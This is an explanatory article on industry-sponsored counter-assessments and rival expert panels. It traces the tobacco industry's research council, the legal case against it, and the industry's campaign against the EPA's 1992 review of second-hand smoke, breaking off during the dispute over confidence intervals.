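# Industry-sponsored counter-assessments and rival expert panels

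## What a counter-assessment is and how to tell whether it worked

A counter-assessment is a review of scientific evidence written to dispute an official assessment or offer an alternative to it. An official assessment is a review that a government or an international body commissions to inform decisions, such as whether to restrict a pesticide or cut carbon dioxide emissions. When the decision threatens an industry's products or profits, the industry or its political allies sometimes pay for their own review, which can look much like the official one. Tobacco companies were funding their own reading of the evidence by the 1950s. Fossil fuel and pesticide interests did so later, and in 2025 a department of the US government convened a panel of this kind.

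The sponsor of a review is whoever pays for it or convenes it, such as a company, trade association, foundation or government. A rival panel is a group of experts whom a sponsor brings together to write a counter-assessment. If the sponsor writes or edits part of the text and the published paper does not disclose this, it is ghostwriting. The usual aim of a counter-assessment is blunting, which means weakening or delaying the effect of the official assessment. These terms apply regardless of who is right about the science, since an official assessment can contain mistakes that a counter-assessment correctly criticizes.

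Counter-assessments are one part of a larger effort by companies to shape science. In *The Science for Profit Model*, Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) reviewed 68 publications on the subject and found eight industries involved, from tobacco and chemicals to gambling. All eight used third parties to deliver their scientific messages and attacked or misrepresented unfavourable research. The review catalogued what companies did and what they hoped to gain, but whether they succeeded is a separate question that is harder to answer.

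### Where an official assessment gets its authority

Few of the people who act on a scientific assessment can check it themselves. Ministers, judges and journalists have to go largely by where it came from and how its authors worked. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, drew on case studies of climate, acid rain, biosafety and water management, and concluded that an assessment is influential only if its users find it salient (relevant to a decision they face), credible as science, and legitimate (produced by a fair process that took account of the people with a stake in it). Meeting all three conditions did not guarantee influence. Clark and colleagues had expected the content of reports to explain most of the differences between assessments, but they ended by advising practitioners to "focus on the process, not the report."

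The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science for governments, has an unusually elaborate process. Two UN bodies gave it its public mandate when they founded it in 1988, with the endorsement of the General Assembly, and it now has 195 member states. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau selects them. For the seventh assessment report, the bureau appointed 664 experts from 111 countries out of 3,771 nominees, after a check for conflicts of interest (IPCC, 2025).

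Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), outside experts then review a first draft, normally for eight weeks, and governments and experts comment on a second. Two to four review editors normally oversee each chapter. The panel later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Authors should also describe differing views that have significant scientific support, including minority positions. Finally, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They "accept" the longer underlying chapters without debating every sentence, which means they agree that the chapters are comprehensive, objective and balanced.

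That last step is political as well as scientific. *Politics of approval*, a study of how governments approve IPCC summaries, says the struggle over climate change inside the IPCC is most visible in the approval session, because the approved sentences are then used in ministers' speeches, press coverage and negotiations. Approval also gives the text much of its force, because a government whose delegates agreed to a sentence will find it harder to dispute later.

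Government approval is not essential, however. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization body that classifies causes of cancer, gives government representatives no part in its evaluations. Its authority depends more on who takes part. Under its rules (IARC, 2019), a working group of scientists without conflicts of interest meets for about eight days and aims for consensus. An expert with useful knowledge and a conflict of interest may attend as an "invited specialist", but may not write about the cancer data or join in the evaluation. Observers may watch but should not try to influence the meeting. IARC publishes participants' names and declared interests about two months beforehand so that outsiders can report undeclared conflicts. It forbids anyone to lobby the participants.

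### What a sponsor can copy

With enough money, a sponsor can reproduce almost everything a reader sees in these assessments, including the length, the chapter headings, the summary for policymakers and the list of professors. Legg and colleagues list publications that emulate peer-reviewed work among the standard techniques. For example, a company holds a symposium, and its allies then cite the unreviewed proceedings as if they had been peer-reviewed. A sponsor can also use a neutral name, as Coca-Cola did when it created a Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness and issued statements about nutrition under the institute's name instead of its own.

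The official process is harder to copy. No company can buy a public mandate or the agreement of 195 states. A sponsor could publish hostile comments in full and let an independent body choose its authors, but it would then lose control of the conclusion, which is usually what it is paying for. Official procedure is also slow. The IPCC's seventh cycle began in July 2023 and will end in late 2029. A rival panel can work much faster, though less thoroughly, and speed matters a lot when a decision is imminent.

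A counter-assessment can succeed without matching the official one on every count. Clark and colleagues stress that credibility and legitimacy are judgements that audiences make, and audiences differ. A legislator who already distrusts the United Nations may find a privately funded panel fairer than the official one. A sponsor can also gain by lowering trust in the official assessment, even if few people trust the counter-assessment. Clark and colleagues suggest that an assessment's influence depends on competition from other sources of information, but they class this as speculative because only one or two of their cases supported it.

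### Four forms

A research council is an industry-funded body that gives grants to scientists and speaks about the evidence in its own name. It can operate for decades and need not answer any particular report. Over time it builds up studies, grant-holders and public statements that the industry can use when an unwelcome report arrives. The tobacco companies' council is the model. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* recounts that litigation settlements forced it to close in the late 1990s.

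The science committee of a trade association claims less independence. Its members are typically company scientists and consultants, who do much of their work inside the official procedure by reading drafts and sending in comments. The IPCC allows this, since observer organisations may nominate authors and non-government experts may review both drafts, but IARC mostly does not. Comments from such a committee prove little by themselves, because open review is partly meant to draw sound objections from interested parties. Evidence that the committee's members told each other something different from what they told the reviewers would be a much stronger sign of blunting.

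A parallel panel imitates an official one. It has its own authors and chapters, covers much the same literature and reaches a different conclusion. The Heartland Institute, a US think tank, even called its version the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change.

Finally, a government may convene a panel because it wants a different answer from the one existing assessments give, as the US Energy Department did with its Climate Working Group in 2025. Such a panel has a public mandate, which private sponsors lack, but readers still need to check how the government chose the authors and whether anyone outside the group reviewed the text before officials began to use it.

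### Dissent, industry research and the sponsor's interest

A counter-assessment has a sponsor, is presented as a judgment of the evidence as a whole, and is meant for people who make decisions. Scientists often dispute official assessments without producing one. A toxicologist who thinks IARC has misread some animal studies, for example, publishes an argument, other specialists answer it, and the debate stays largely among them. The distinction can be hard to draw because some members of rival panels are sincere dissenters who held their views long before anyone offered them a platform. In those cases the sponsor provides the occasion, the staff and the publicity.

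Industry funding alone does not make research suspect. Corporate funding has helped advance many branches of science, as *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* notes before discussing the harm it can do. Regulators commonly require manufacturers to test their own products. In legitimate industry research, the company discloses its role, the scientists are free to publish whatever they find, and outsiders can examine the methods. By contrast, Legg and colleagues report that the gambling industry has required scientists to sign away their right to publish.

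A sponsor's interest is therefore a reason to examine a finding more closely, but it does not by itself make the finding false. Legg and colleagues applied this principle to the studies they reviewed, five of which had authors who declared funding from the industries in question or another conflict of interest. The reviewers kept these five studies, analysed them separately, and found no substantive difference from the rest.

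Accurate research can also mislead, and this is harder to detect. When independent studies began to link smoking to cancer, the tobacco industry paid for work on other possible causes, including hormones and "nervous tension". Each study could be methodologically sound while the programme as a whole drew attention away from cigarettes. Checking individual experiments would not reveal this, but comparing the questions the sponsor funded with the questions that mattered would. Reviews need a similar comparison, between the studies they include and the studies available. A review of bisphenol A, a chemical used in food cans, found no toxicity at low levels. The American Plastics Council had paid for it, but the more telling criticism was that it included only a minority of the available studies, which anyone can verify by counting, regardless of who funded the review.

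### Four outcomes

The European Environment Agency, in its account of the tobacco industry and second-hand smoke, observes that interest groups often have two major goals, influencing policy-making and litigation. A sponsor may also influence the official text before it is final, or the press and public after it appears. An effect could show up in any of these four places, but in each, something other than the counter-assessment could have caused it.

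| Outcome | What would point to an effect | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the official assessment | Authors soften or drop a finding, and drafts or comments tie the change to the counter-assessment | Ordinary peer review, new studies, bargaining between governments |
| The decision it informed | Officials rely on the counter-assessment when they weaken, postpone or reject a measure | Lobbying, campaign money, the cost of the measure, a change of government |
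| The courts | Judges or juries give it weight, or it changes the terms of a settlement | Other evidence in the case, rules on expert testimony |
| The press and public | Coverage or opinion shifts among people who encountered it | Statements by party leaders, journalists' habit of quoting two sides |

A counter-assessment that succeeds in one row may succeed or fail in the others. For example, a report that doesn't change the official text may still be useful to a defence lawyer.

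Effects on the text are easy to miss. Stecuła, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation*, note that misinformation can "seep" into scientific research and debate. An author who expects an attack may write more cautiously from the start, and the drafts will not show what he or she decided to leave out. Effects on public opinion are easy to overstate, because a change in opinion may have another cause. Stecuła and colleagues judge campaigns against climate science to have been "at least somewhat effective" in making people doubt human-caused warming, especially in the United States. But they also report that Americans take their views on climate from party leaders, and that contrarian groups did not get especially heavy coverage when media attention to climate peaked, after 2006.

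### Separating a panel from everything around it

People usually care most about the decision row of the table, where attribution is also most difficult. The Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions, passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and failed in the Senate the following year. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, tried to measure how lobbying affected the bill's chances. They combined lobbying records with a forecast of how the bill would change the market value of listed companies to identify which firms expected to gain and which expected to lose. Lobbying by the expected losers was more effective. Using a game-theoretic model to interpret that result, they calculated that lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chances by 13 percentage points. UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying* reports the drop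 as 55% to 42% and puts the companies' spending at more than $700 million.

The exact figure depends on the model, but it suggests that lobbying has a sizeable effect of its own, and lobbying was only one of the pressures on the bill. In emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng lists other causes that people often cite: the Democrats lost their filibuster-proof majority when Senator Ted Kennedy died, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party was on the rise. Anyone crediting a rival climate panel with the bill's defeat would first have to account for lobbying and these other causes.

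Even with better data on lobbying, the effect of a counter-assessment would be hard to isolate. An expensive regulation gives companies a reason to hire lobbyists, donate to campaigns and pay for a counter-assessment, but the expense would make governments hesitate even without these efforts. Panels will therefore tend to appear in disputes where regulation was likely to stall anyway. The activities also overlap. When a lobbyist hands a legislator a rival panel's report, it may be impossible to tell how much the report added to the lobbying. The best available evidence is usually a dated memo, a passage that officials copied into a rule, or a similar dispute in which nobody convened a panel, rather than a percentage estimate of the panel's effect.

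A delay that follows a counter-assessment may have another cause. Suppose that a health ministry plans to publish an assessment of an industrial solvent in March. In February the manufacturers release a report by eight professors who find the evidence weak, and the ministry's assessment comes out eighteen months late. The trade press credits the professors. But the ministry's files show that legislators had cut the assessment unit's budget the previous October, after lobbying by the same manufacturers, and that managers had moved the publication date in November, before the manufacturers recruited any of the professors. The panel therefore caused none of the delay. It may have softened a sentence in the final text, but showing that would require separate evidence.

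The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its assessment of second-hand smoke in December 1992, two and a half years late. Landman and Glantz (2009) attribute the delay to Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" strategy, a set of political and administrative tactics. The tobacco industry was also contesting the science in those years, so no one could tell from the publication date alone which effort had caused the delay.

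## The tobacco companies' research council, 1954–1998

By the early 1950s, the tobacco companies faced evidence that cigarettes were killing smokers. Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. By the end of 1953, researchers had published at least five epidemiological studies on the subject, and others were examining the cancer-causing substances in tobacco smoke.

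The companies set up their research council ten years before the US Surgeon General's full review of this evidence, so they had no official assessment to answer.

### The Frank Statement

On 14 December 1953 Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, brought the heads of the largest US cigarette companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York to meet the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to TobaccoTactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*, the firm advised them to stop denying the findings and say that more research was needed. John Hill, who ran the firm, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, and they agreed to form the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

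The committee announced itself on 4 January 1954 in an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The advertisement said that medical research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities disagreed about which was responsible, and that nobody had proved cigarettes were among them. It added that the statistics against smoking could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life. The companies promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", led by a scientist of national repute and guided by an advisory board of scientists with no stake in the industry.

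The Frank Statement was in effect a very short counter-assessment, but it had no scientific authors and no references that a reader could check. The promised research body would supply the authority that the statement lacked.

Some of what the advertisement said was defensible at the time. Judge Gladys Kessler, who later heard the federal government's case against the companies, concluded that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964, although the evidence was growing. She criticised the companies for publicly denying evidence they privately recognised, and for continuing to do so for decades after the consensus formed.

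### How the council chose its research

Seven cigarette companies and seven other tobacco businesses, including growers' associations and auction warehouses, founded the committee. It became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and a non-profit corporation in 1971. Harmon McAllister, its last scientific director, described its procedures in detail in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.*, written testimony that the companies submitted during the federal trial. He was not a neutral witness, because he was by then a part-time consultant to the dissolved council, but he had read its files closely.

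From 1971 the companies' representatives sat on a board of directors, which set the budget. Until 1991 every chairman was a retired tobacco executive. A separate scientific advisory board judged grant applications. Apart from the scientific director, its members worked at universities, hospitals and research institutes, and none had been a tobacco company employee.

The council's first scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist. One of his deputies, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, which the sugar industry created in 1943 to fund research that supported its position. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* suggests that Hockett was well placed to pass on what the sugar companies had learned. If he did, the tobacco companies were adapting an existing kind of organisation on a larger scale.

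In its final years the council chose its grants in two stages. Three board members with relevant expertise read a short preliminary application. If they rated it highly enough, the applicant submitted a full proposal and two members wrote detailed reviews. The whole board then discussed the proposal at a two- or three-day meeting in New York, and members scored it from 1 to 5 by secret ballot. Staff averaged and ranked the scores, and the scientific director made the awards, usually in rank order. He sometimes moved a slightly lower-ranked project up to keep a balance between fields, such as heart and lung disease. A typical round had about 100 applications.

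At first the board picked the grants itself, but in 1957 it had a subcommittee of Little, Hockett and one other scientist allocate the money. Outside scientists reviewed applications throughout, and much of the system resembled that of a public funding agency.

However, the board could choose only among projects that the council was willing to consider, and the council would not fund research comparing the health effects of different cigarette brands. McAllister attributed this to antitrust law, which limits what competing companies may do together. The concern was probably genuine, since the Justice Department had written to Hahn about the new committee within three weeks of the Frank Statement. Even so, the restriction excluded a question that mattered a great deal to smokers trying to choose a less dangerous cigarette.

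In 1978 the council's directors authorised its lawyers to check that projects were legally permissible for the council, and for several years the lawyers reviewed some of the grant applications. According to McAllister, the same lawyers also represented one or more of the tobacco companies.

### The publicity staff and the special projects

From the start, the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the committee for the industry from offices one floor below its own in the Empire State Building. The council issued newsletters, press releases and 40 annual reports, which summarised the papers its grant-holders had published. A single annual report, with the council's name on the cover, could contain hundreds of abstracts from respectable journals. The council sent these reports to the dean and library of every US medical school, and to science writers in the popular press.

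From 1966 to 1990 the council also administered money for "special projects", which did not compete for grants in the ordinary way. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) alleged in its pretrial proposed findings that the industry's lawyers recommended the projects, the companies approved them, and the lawyers then helped to administer them. Kessler broadly accepted this in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), where she treated special projects as joint research directed by executives and lawyers, and discussed them alongside the companies' efforts to develop witnesses for court cases.

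In a passage that Discover's *Seven Days to Go* reproduces, she found that the lawyers told scientists what research they should and should not do, and vetted scientific papers before publication. She found that the lawyers also looked for "friendly" witnesses, supported them with grants, paid them very large fees and often concealed the connection.

The companies distinguished special projects from the grants that the advisory board had reviewed. This distinction protects the reputation of the ordinary grant-holders, most of whom had nothing to do with the lawyers, but it does less to protect the council's. The council was known for careful peer review, yet it also passed money to projects that lawyers had picked. An outsider who saw its name on a paper would have needed to know which kind of funding the work had received.

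### What the grants paid for

The industry reported spending more than $300 million on research through the council over about forty years. In 1959 Little listed the council's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. The list did not include cigarettes, though everything on it could plausibly affect cancer or heart disease.

In January 1963 Covington & Burling, a law firm that advised the companies' trade association, the Tobacco Institute, wrote a confidential report on strategy. Its lawyers called most of the committee's research diffuse and basic, and "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory". Their description is credible because they wrote it for the industry's private use and had no reason to embarrass the industry.

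In 1958, staff at Liggett & Myers, a cigarette company that was not among the committee's founders, wrote that almost all the projects the advisory board supported had no direct relation to smoking and lung cancer. They also thought that its constant statements of "not proven", despite mounting evidence, had thoroughly discredited the committee. TobaccoTactics records that the American Cancer Society made a similar complaint in public that year, so the criticism did not come only from a competitor that might have been glad to find fault.

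Funding basic research can reasonably be defended, because nobody in the 1950s understood how a normal cell becomes cancerous, and knowledge of heredity or hormones might have helped to explain it. A charity with the same grant list would have attracted little criticism. But the companies had promised smokers an investigation of tobacco and health, and were telling them that the case against cigarettes was unproven. A sponsor who wanted to settle that question would have spent heavily on studies that could have come out against cigarettes. The lawyers' report covers only the first decade. McAllister testified that the council's research changed over time and came to include work on nicotine, though by then the main question about lung cancer had been answered.

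### What the grant-holders believed

Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues (1991) surveyed the council's grant-holders, at a time when it was spending $18 million a year, for *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards of cigarette smoking*. The vast majority believed that smoking is an addiction that causes a wide range of serious and often fatal diseases. According to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*, 93% of the scientists surveyed "strongly believe" that smoking causes most deaths from lung cancer. These answers suggest that the council was not paying scientists to doubt that smoking was harmful.

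The industry replied that it sponsored studies without regard to their results. The survey partly supports that reply, because a council that selected grant-holders for their doubts would have received very different answers. But the same finding undermines the industry's public position. Cummings and colleagues concluded that the companies would not accept even the opinions of scientists they had judged worthy of funding. The survey can't show what grant-holders thought in 1955, when the evidence was newer, and a scientist's opinion about smoking doesn't show why the council approved the scientist's proposal.

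Honest research drew attention away from cigarettes and gave the industry work it could cite in its defence. A biochemist with a council grant could study how cells make proteins, publish accurate results and privately tell patients to stop smoking. The industry could still cite the grant as proof that it was investigating the problem, and the continuing investigation as proof that the problem remained unsolved. It publicised its spending for the same reason, because a smoker might suppose that if so much money had not produced a conclusive answer, there was no answer yet. Most of the studies did not test whether cigarettes cause cancer, so they could go on indefinitely without settling the matter.

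The council also benefited from the prestige of the scientists it funded. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* reports that the council boasted of having supported the immunology research for which Baruj Benacerraf won a Nobel prize. That research was excellent, but it had no bearing on whether the Frank Statement was true. Still, a journalist or legislator might reasonably have assumed that an organisation that supported such work was also a reliable guide to lung cancer. In *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, which Science published in the mid-1990s, critics warned grant-holders that the industry could use them in this way even if they kept their independence.

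A group of leading epidemiologists and statisticians had already answered the argument for endless research in 1959, when they reviewed the criticisms of the evidence on smoking in detail. They agreed that there was more to learn, but wrote that a rule against judging what was already known until the last piece of evidence came in "would be a novel one for science".

### Dissolution

By the mid-1990s states and individuals were suing the companies over the harm caused by smoking. In June 1997 the manufacturers agreed with several state attorneys general to support federal legislation that would have disbanded the council, and the council's chairman suspended new grants. Congress did not pass the legislation, but in May 1998 the companies settled a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota on terms that required them to dissolve the council. It formally dissolved on 6 November.

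By McAllister's account, the Minnesota settlement had already ensured that the council would close. Historical accounts usually attribute the closure to the Master Settlement Agreement, which the companies and a large group of states concluded later in 1998. That agreement also required the companies to close the council, along with the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which funded work on second-hand smoke. The council paid out the last of its existing grants by the end of March 1999.

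The council left an unusually full record. Under the Minnesota judgment, it sent about 341,000 pages of research documents to the US Food and Drug Administration and put more than 1.6 million pages on a public website. Much of what historians know about counter-assessments comes from tobacco files like these. Other industries may have behaved better or worse, but few have had to open their archives as fully.

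### United States v. Philip Morris

In September 1999 the federal government sued the major cigarette manufacturers, the council and the Tobacco Institute under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which covers groups that commit a pattern of crimes such as fraud. The government also asked the companies to repay some of its medical spending, but Kessler dismissed those claims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. She heard the rest without a jury in a nine-month trial that began in September 2004.

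The companies defended the council as a genuine scientific organisation. McAllister testified that independent scientists had done all the research, that the directors had played no part in choosing grants apart from the lawyers' review after 1978, and that the results had appeared in thousands of articles. He also discussed the Surgeon General's citations of council-funded work, the National Cancer Institute scientists who had served on the advisory board, and council-funded papers that reported links between smoking and disease. In the wider case, the companies argued that any fraud had ended long ago and was unlikely to recur because of the Master Settlement Agreement.

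Kessler ruled against the defendants in August 2006. She called the original committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle" that rested on the premise of independent research. She found that every defendant had repeatedly and falsely denied that smoking harmed health, and that they had known of the scientific consensus by January 1964 at the latest. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, a later opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, she restated these findings and listed four other deceptions. The companies had lied about addiction, second-hand smoke, the benefits of "light" and low-tar cigarettes, and their control of nicotine levels. She also found that they had continued to mislead the public after the government sued.

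Most of McAllister's account of the grants programme is compatible with this ruling. Outside scientists could have voted honestly on the grants even if the companies used the results dishonestly, and Kessler's central finding concerned what the companies told the public. The defence was weakest on the special projects, where lawyers had taken over the choice of research.

In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability but ordered the council and the Tobacco Institute dismissed from the case because they had already dissolved. The manufacturers did not have to surrender their profits, because the law allowed only remedies that would prevent future violations. They did have to publish corrective statements. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports that Kessler's ruling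 also barred them from re-creating the form or function of the industry's research bodies.

### Did the council buy time?

Scientists and officials concluded that smoking causes cancer despite the council's work. In 1957, three years after the Frank Statement, a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute found the case proved "beyond a reasonable doubt". By the early 1960s the Surgeon General had issued two statements to the same effect, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The Surgeon General's full report followed in January 1964. The council corresponded with the committee that wrote it, but the committee still found that smoking causes disease. Kessler dated the consensus to this report.

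Any effect the council had came later. In May 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, wrote a memo to the institute's president describing the industry's approach over nearly twenty years. In Kessler's extract from the memo, quoted by SourceWatch, Panzer called the approach "a holding strategy" of creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it, and listed encouraging scientific research as one part of it. The memo is good evidence of what the industry wanted from the council. A holding strategy is meant to gain time, and the companies kept saying that the case was unproven until 1999.

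Historians such as Robert Proctor of Stanford and Allan Brandt of Harvard, who gave written testimony for the U.S. Department of Justice, have argued that the strategy worked. On this view, company spokesmen could sound responsible at every stage by pointing to a research programme under eminent scientists, when simply denying the evidence would have sounded self-interested. This gave smokers a reason to put off quitting and politicians a reason to put off acting. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* attributes "significant delays in addressing tobacco's harm" to the industry's disinformation as a whole, of which the council was one part.

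Kessler's ruling establishes what the companies knew and intended, but not how many years the council gained for them. Under the fraud laws that the government used, it had to prove a scheme to deceive. It did not have to prove that the scheme had succeeded or identify anyone who had smoked longer because of a false statement.

There is also a strong case that other things mattered more. Nicotine is addictive, and Kessler found that the companies designed cigarettes to deliver enough of it to keep smokers addicted. Someone who accepted the 1964 report could still find it very hard to stop. Advertising also influenced people who accepted the report. Because they believed low-tar brands were less harmful, many smokers switched to them instead of quitting, which suggests that they already thought ordinary cigarettes were dangerous. For those smokers, the false promise of a safer product probably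 did more harm than the claim that the science was unsettled.

The industry also used political tools that had little to do with science. It lobbied against tobacco taxes, advertising restrictions and smoke-free laws, and funded sympathetic candidates, as *Tobacco industry accountability* describes. *Harmful Marketing* gives the example of a campaign that supposedly helped parents keep their children from smoking. The companies introduced it in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people, and its real purpose was to persuade politicians that regulation was unnecessary.

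These explanations overlap with the historians' case. Doubt about the evidence appeals most to people who already have a reason to want it, such as a smoker who can't quit or a legislator from a tobacco-growing state. The epidemiologists who reviewed the evidence in 1959 blamed the resistance to their conclusions on the power of both tobacco and the tobacco industry. Addiction, advertising and lobbying would probably have kept cigarette sales high and regulation weak for many years even without the council. The council's narrower contribution was to help the companies keep disputing the evidence in public after the Surgeon General had reported and, through the special projects, find scientists who would do the same in court.

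## The tobacco industry's answer to the reviews of second-hand smoke

In 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, each concluded that second-hand smoke can cause lung cancer in adults who don't smoke. The cigarette companies had long argued that smokers chose to take a risk. That argument didn't apply to non-smokers who breathed a colleague's smoke, so the findings gave governments grounds to ban smoking in offices, restaurants and bars. But the companies had a better scientific case than they ever had on smoking itself, because the risk to any one non-smoker is small and hard to measure.

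### Why a small risk is hard to measure

Epidemiologists often use relative risk, which is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. A relative risk of 1 means the two rates are equal. For smokers, the relative risk of lung cancer is around 20. For American women who have never smoked but are married to smokers, it is about 1.2, or 20% more cases.

Chance can easily create or hide a difference of that size. Lung cancer is rare in people who have never smoked, so most early studies had few cases. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with their data. If a 95% interval includes 1, they conventionally call the result "not statistically significant". Small studies have wide intervals, which often include 1 even when the risk is real.

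Confounding, in which some other difference between the groups produces the result, is also a bigger problem when the relative risk is small. Only a very powerful hidden cause could produce a relative risk of 20, but a modest difference in diet or occupation might produce one of 1.2. False answers about smoking might do the same. Suppose that 2% of the "never-smokers" married to smokers actually smoke, compared with 1% of those married to non-smokers, and that smoking multiplies their risk of lung cancer by ten. Those married to smokers would then have about 8% more lung cancer even if second-hand smoke were harmless.

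Other errors hide a real effect. Women married to non-smokers still breathed smoke at work and in restaurants, so the studies compared women with more exposure to women with less. In *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, the British epidemiologists Peto and Doll (1986) pointed out that bias could make the estimated risk too high or too low. They thought that second-hand smoke might raise the risk by 20% to 50%, and that it must be assumed to cause some lung cancers, though nobody could say precisely how many.

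These difficulties made misreporting easy. That year the statistician Peter Lee and his colleagues published a study with a relative risk of about 1.1, based on 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer. The interval ran from 0.5 to 2.4, so the data were compatible with anything from half the risk to more than double. *The Times* reported the study under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger" and said it involved over 12,000 people. According to *Passive smoking* (Peto and Doll, 1986), the industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council was exploiting the article within three days. Yet when Lee and his colleagues pooled all the published studies, they found that the risk increased by about 30%.

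Lee later wrote a book arguing that there was no hazard. Law's (1993) review of it, *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, accepted that the absolute risk of lung cancer was small, equivalent to smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day, but criticised the book for not disclosing Lee's consultancy for the tobacco industry.

### The industry's organisations

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. Like the Council for Tobacco Research, it gave grants, but its name did not mention tobacco, and its broader subject allowed it to fund research on everything else that people breathe indoors. Philip Morris was already telling the public that children's respiratory symptoms could come from damp homes, infections, heredity or cooking with gas. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* reports that the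 center took the same approach to asthma in inner-city housing. Outside scientists reviewed many of the center's grants, but tobacco executives approved some projects directly.

The tobacco industry supported the 16 Cities Study, which measured how much smoke American non-smokers breathed at home and at work. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* concludes that the study was meant to forestall regulation of smoking at work, and that the researchers never clearly disclosed how much R.J. Reynolds had contributed to its design and execution. The researchers combined workplaces that restricted smoking with those that didn't, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. The same data, presented separately, showed significant exposure at work.

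Whitecoat was Philip Morris's name for a network of scientific consultants in Europe. In 1988 the company told other manufacturers that it wanted a team of scientists in each region, under a coordinating scientist and American lawyers, to review the literature or do research that would "keep the controversy alive". It preferred people with no previous connection to tobacco companies. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes how the strategy extended to Thailand. *Philip Morris involvement in the development of an air quality laboratory* (Kummerfeldt, Barnoya and Bero, 2009) traces a Latin American network of hired doctors and scientists that included a laboratory in El Salvador.

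The consultants wrote articles, spoke at conferences and briefed officials as individuals, rather than signing a joint report as a rival panel would. An official who heard from four of them might think that four scientists had independently reached the same view.

Philip Morris hired the public relations firm APCO to create The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, founded in 1993 to oppose "junk science" in general. A Philip Morris strategy document described the credibility of the EPA as "defeatable, but not on the basis of ETS [second-hand smoke] alone". The company wanted to unite all the agency's enemies, and it was also working with think tanks such as the Heartland Institute. APCO planned to choose cities for the coalition's launch partly by whether they had credible local members, industries that might join and local examples of "unsound science" to offer reporters.

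Ong and Glantz (2001), in *Constructing "sound science" and "good epidemiology"*, found that Philip Morris recruited other industries and brought in other issues to obscure its own role. In Europe the programme included a proposed code of "good epidemiological practices". Such codes can be useful, and the chemical industry already had one, but the tobacco version called for regulators to reject evidence of any relative risk below 2, as Legg and colleagues describe. Epidemiologists treat small relative risks with caution, for the reasons above, but a fixed threshold would have ruled out action on second-hand smoke however many studies agreed. UCSF (2001) reports that seemingly independent seminars promoted the code in several countries between 1994 and 2000.

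### The EPA's 1992 assessment

The EPA's *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (1992) classified second-hand smoke as a Group A carcinogen, meaning that it is known to cause cancer in humans. Part of the agency's argument was that second-hand smoke contains virtually all the carcinogens that smokers inhale, that non-smokers absorb it, and that the risk to smokers extends down to low doses. The agency considered these points sufficient by themselves to justify the classification.

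It also reviewed 30 studies from eight countries, most of which compared women who had never smoked and whose husbands smoked with those whose husbands did not. Twenty-four found a higher risk among the smokers' wives, nine of them statistically significant. All 17 studies that recorded the level of exposure found a higher risk in the most exposed group. This consistency was stronger evidence than any single result, because chance would have produced many more results in the other direction.

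The agency estimated that second-hand smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. It began with the 11 US studies, which gave a pooled relative risk of 1.19 after a correction for smokers who had said they were non-smokers. It then raised this figure to 1.59 to allow for the smoke that women breathed from sources other than their husbands, whether or not their husbands smoked, and extended the result to men and former smokers. It attributed 800 of the deaths to a spouse's smoke and the other 2,200 to smoke at work and elsewhere. When the agency varied the two most uncertain inputs, the total ranged from 400 to 7,000.

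The fiercest argument was about the confidence interval around the agency's estimate of 1.19. The agency reported a 90% interval, from 1.04 to 1.35, which is narrower than the usual 95% interval and so excludes 1 more easily. The agency's 1990 draft had used 95%, according to Schachtman Law's *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests*, a lawyer's critical account of the dispute. Geoffrey Kabat, an epidemiologist on the agency's outside review panel, warned that changing the method partway through would look like an attempt to influence the result.

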